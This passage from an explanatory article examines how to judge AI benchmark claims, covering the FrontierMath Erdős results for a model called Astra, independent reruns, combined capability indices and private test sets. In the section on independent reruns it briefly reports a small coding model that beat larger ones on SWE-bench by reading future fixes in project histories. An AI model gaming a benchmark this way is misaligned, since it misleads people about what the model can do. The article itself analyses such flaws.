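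Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely say how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, therefore chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

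Astra solved two of the 68, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's price was not yet public, so its attempts ran with nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which cost $405.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes extra attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved problems at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved the original two every time it tried them. The other three took more attempts, and one of them was a question from about 1931 that Erdős described as perhaps his first serious problem.

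The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can itself take a great deal of work. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. On the other hand, Bloom's list reflects his tastes as well as Erdős's. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a single topic in number theory, so one new idea might solve several at once.

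By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them through OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Because Bloom had fixed the list beforehand, people could see what share of it the release covered, but that share does not show what a model can do for $300.

The Tier 4 gain is more credible than the one on SWE-Bench Pro because Epoch AI corrected the problems and tested models again, the held-out results limit how much of the gain leaked answers could explain, and another company's model came close. The Erdős results also show that Astra can sometimes solve problems whose answers nobody knows.

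Astra's ten results do not show how much of the advance is due to Astra. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Sol and Fable have since proved one of them in ordinary chat sessions. Knowing that a proof exists makes it easier to find, but earlier models may also have been able to solve problems that nobody had given them.

A high Tier 4 score also does not show that a model can write a proof that mathematicians would learn from, or choose a question worth answering. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the statement of a key lemma than to prove it. The gain also does not automatically carry over to other fields. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Fable 5.1 on a combined mathematics score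 but trails it on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

### Independent reruns

An outside tester can run every model the same way and has less reason to choose flattering settings. Outsiders also find faults that a developer missed or did not disclose. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a small model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. An outside developer then found that the model had been reading future fixes in the projects' history.

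A rerun of a benchmark uses the same tasks, so broken tests and answers the model has memorized can still affect the score. A bad connection to the model can also distort the result. The AI company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-Bench between its own way of connecting to its model and the standard ones. Epoch AI cannot share FrontierMath's core problems with other testers without OpenAI's written permission, so readers depend heavily on Epoch AI's own runs.

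### Combined indices

An index that pools many benchmarks is less vulnerable to a flaw in any one of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

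The formula also shows why saturated tests are uninformative. Going from 39 to 40 correct answers out of 41 takes as large a rise in C as going from 50% to 67%. One lucky answer near the maximum score can therefore look like a big improvement in capability, unless the index includes other benchmarks hard enough to correct the error.

The index's main weakness is that a single number cannot show that a model is better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. They also suspect the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Google DeepMind, which builds some of the models in the data, paid for the work. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used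 different harnesses, so faults that affect many benchmarks in the same direction will affect the index too.

A reported gain also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's index puts Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two models perform similarly on the main index from Artificial Analysis. A buyer would have to check the individual tests in each index to see which is closer to their own work.

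### A reader's own tasks

Readers can also test a model on their own problems that have never been online. These can match the reader's work exactly, and no company has had a reason to optimize for them. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* took this approach when OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model scored 32% on FrontierMath. The author tried models on ninth-grade competition problems, and the models seemed to be "going in circles".

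Small private tests are very noisy. If two models each solve about half of 20 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is 16 points, so only a gap of more than about 30 points is convincing. Comparing the models task by task and repeating each task several times both reduce the noise. Readers may also be poor at getting the best work out of a model. The post's author admits that OpenAI's methods might have raised the scores on his problems too, although he doubts they would have made a big difference.

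Private tasks are best for deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, but one person's tasks cover too little to be a good test of whether AI in general has improved.

### Dismissing a real gain

Readers who know about these problems can make the opposite mistake and ignore any score from a flawed test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Those errors probably made the scores understate the models' ability. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 38%. If all 19 faulty problems in that set were impossible as written, it had solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%.

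The useful test of a benchmark flaw is whether it favours the newer model, and by how much. Retrieval favours newer models, but it probably explains only part of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's secret funding of FrontierMath was a good reason to ask for held-out results. Those results showed no advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen, so the funding became a much weaker reason to reject the scores.

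When the question is whether a model is dangerous, wrongly dismissing a gain can do more harm than wrongly accepting one, so it is safer to use the high end of the gain's plausible range. A company deciding whether to replace its current model should use the low end.
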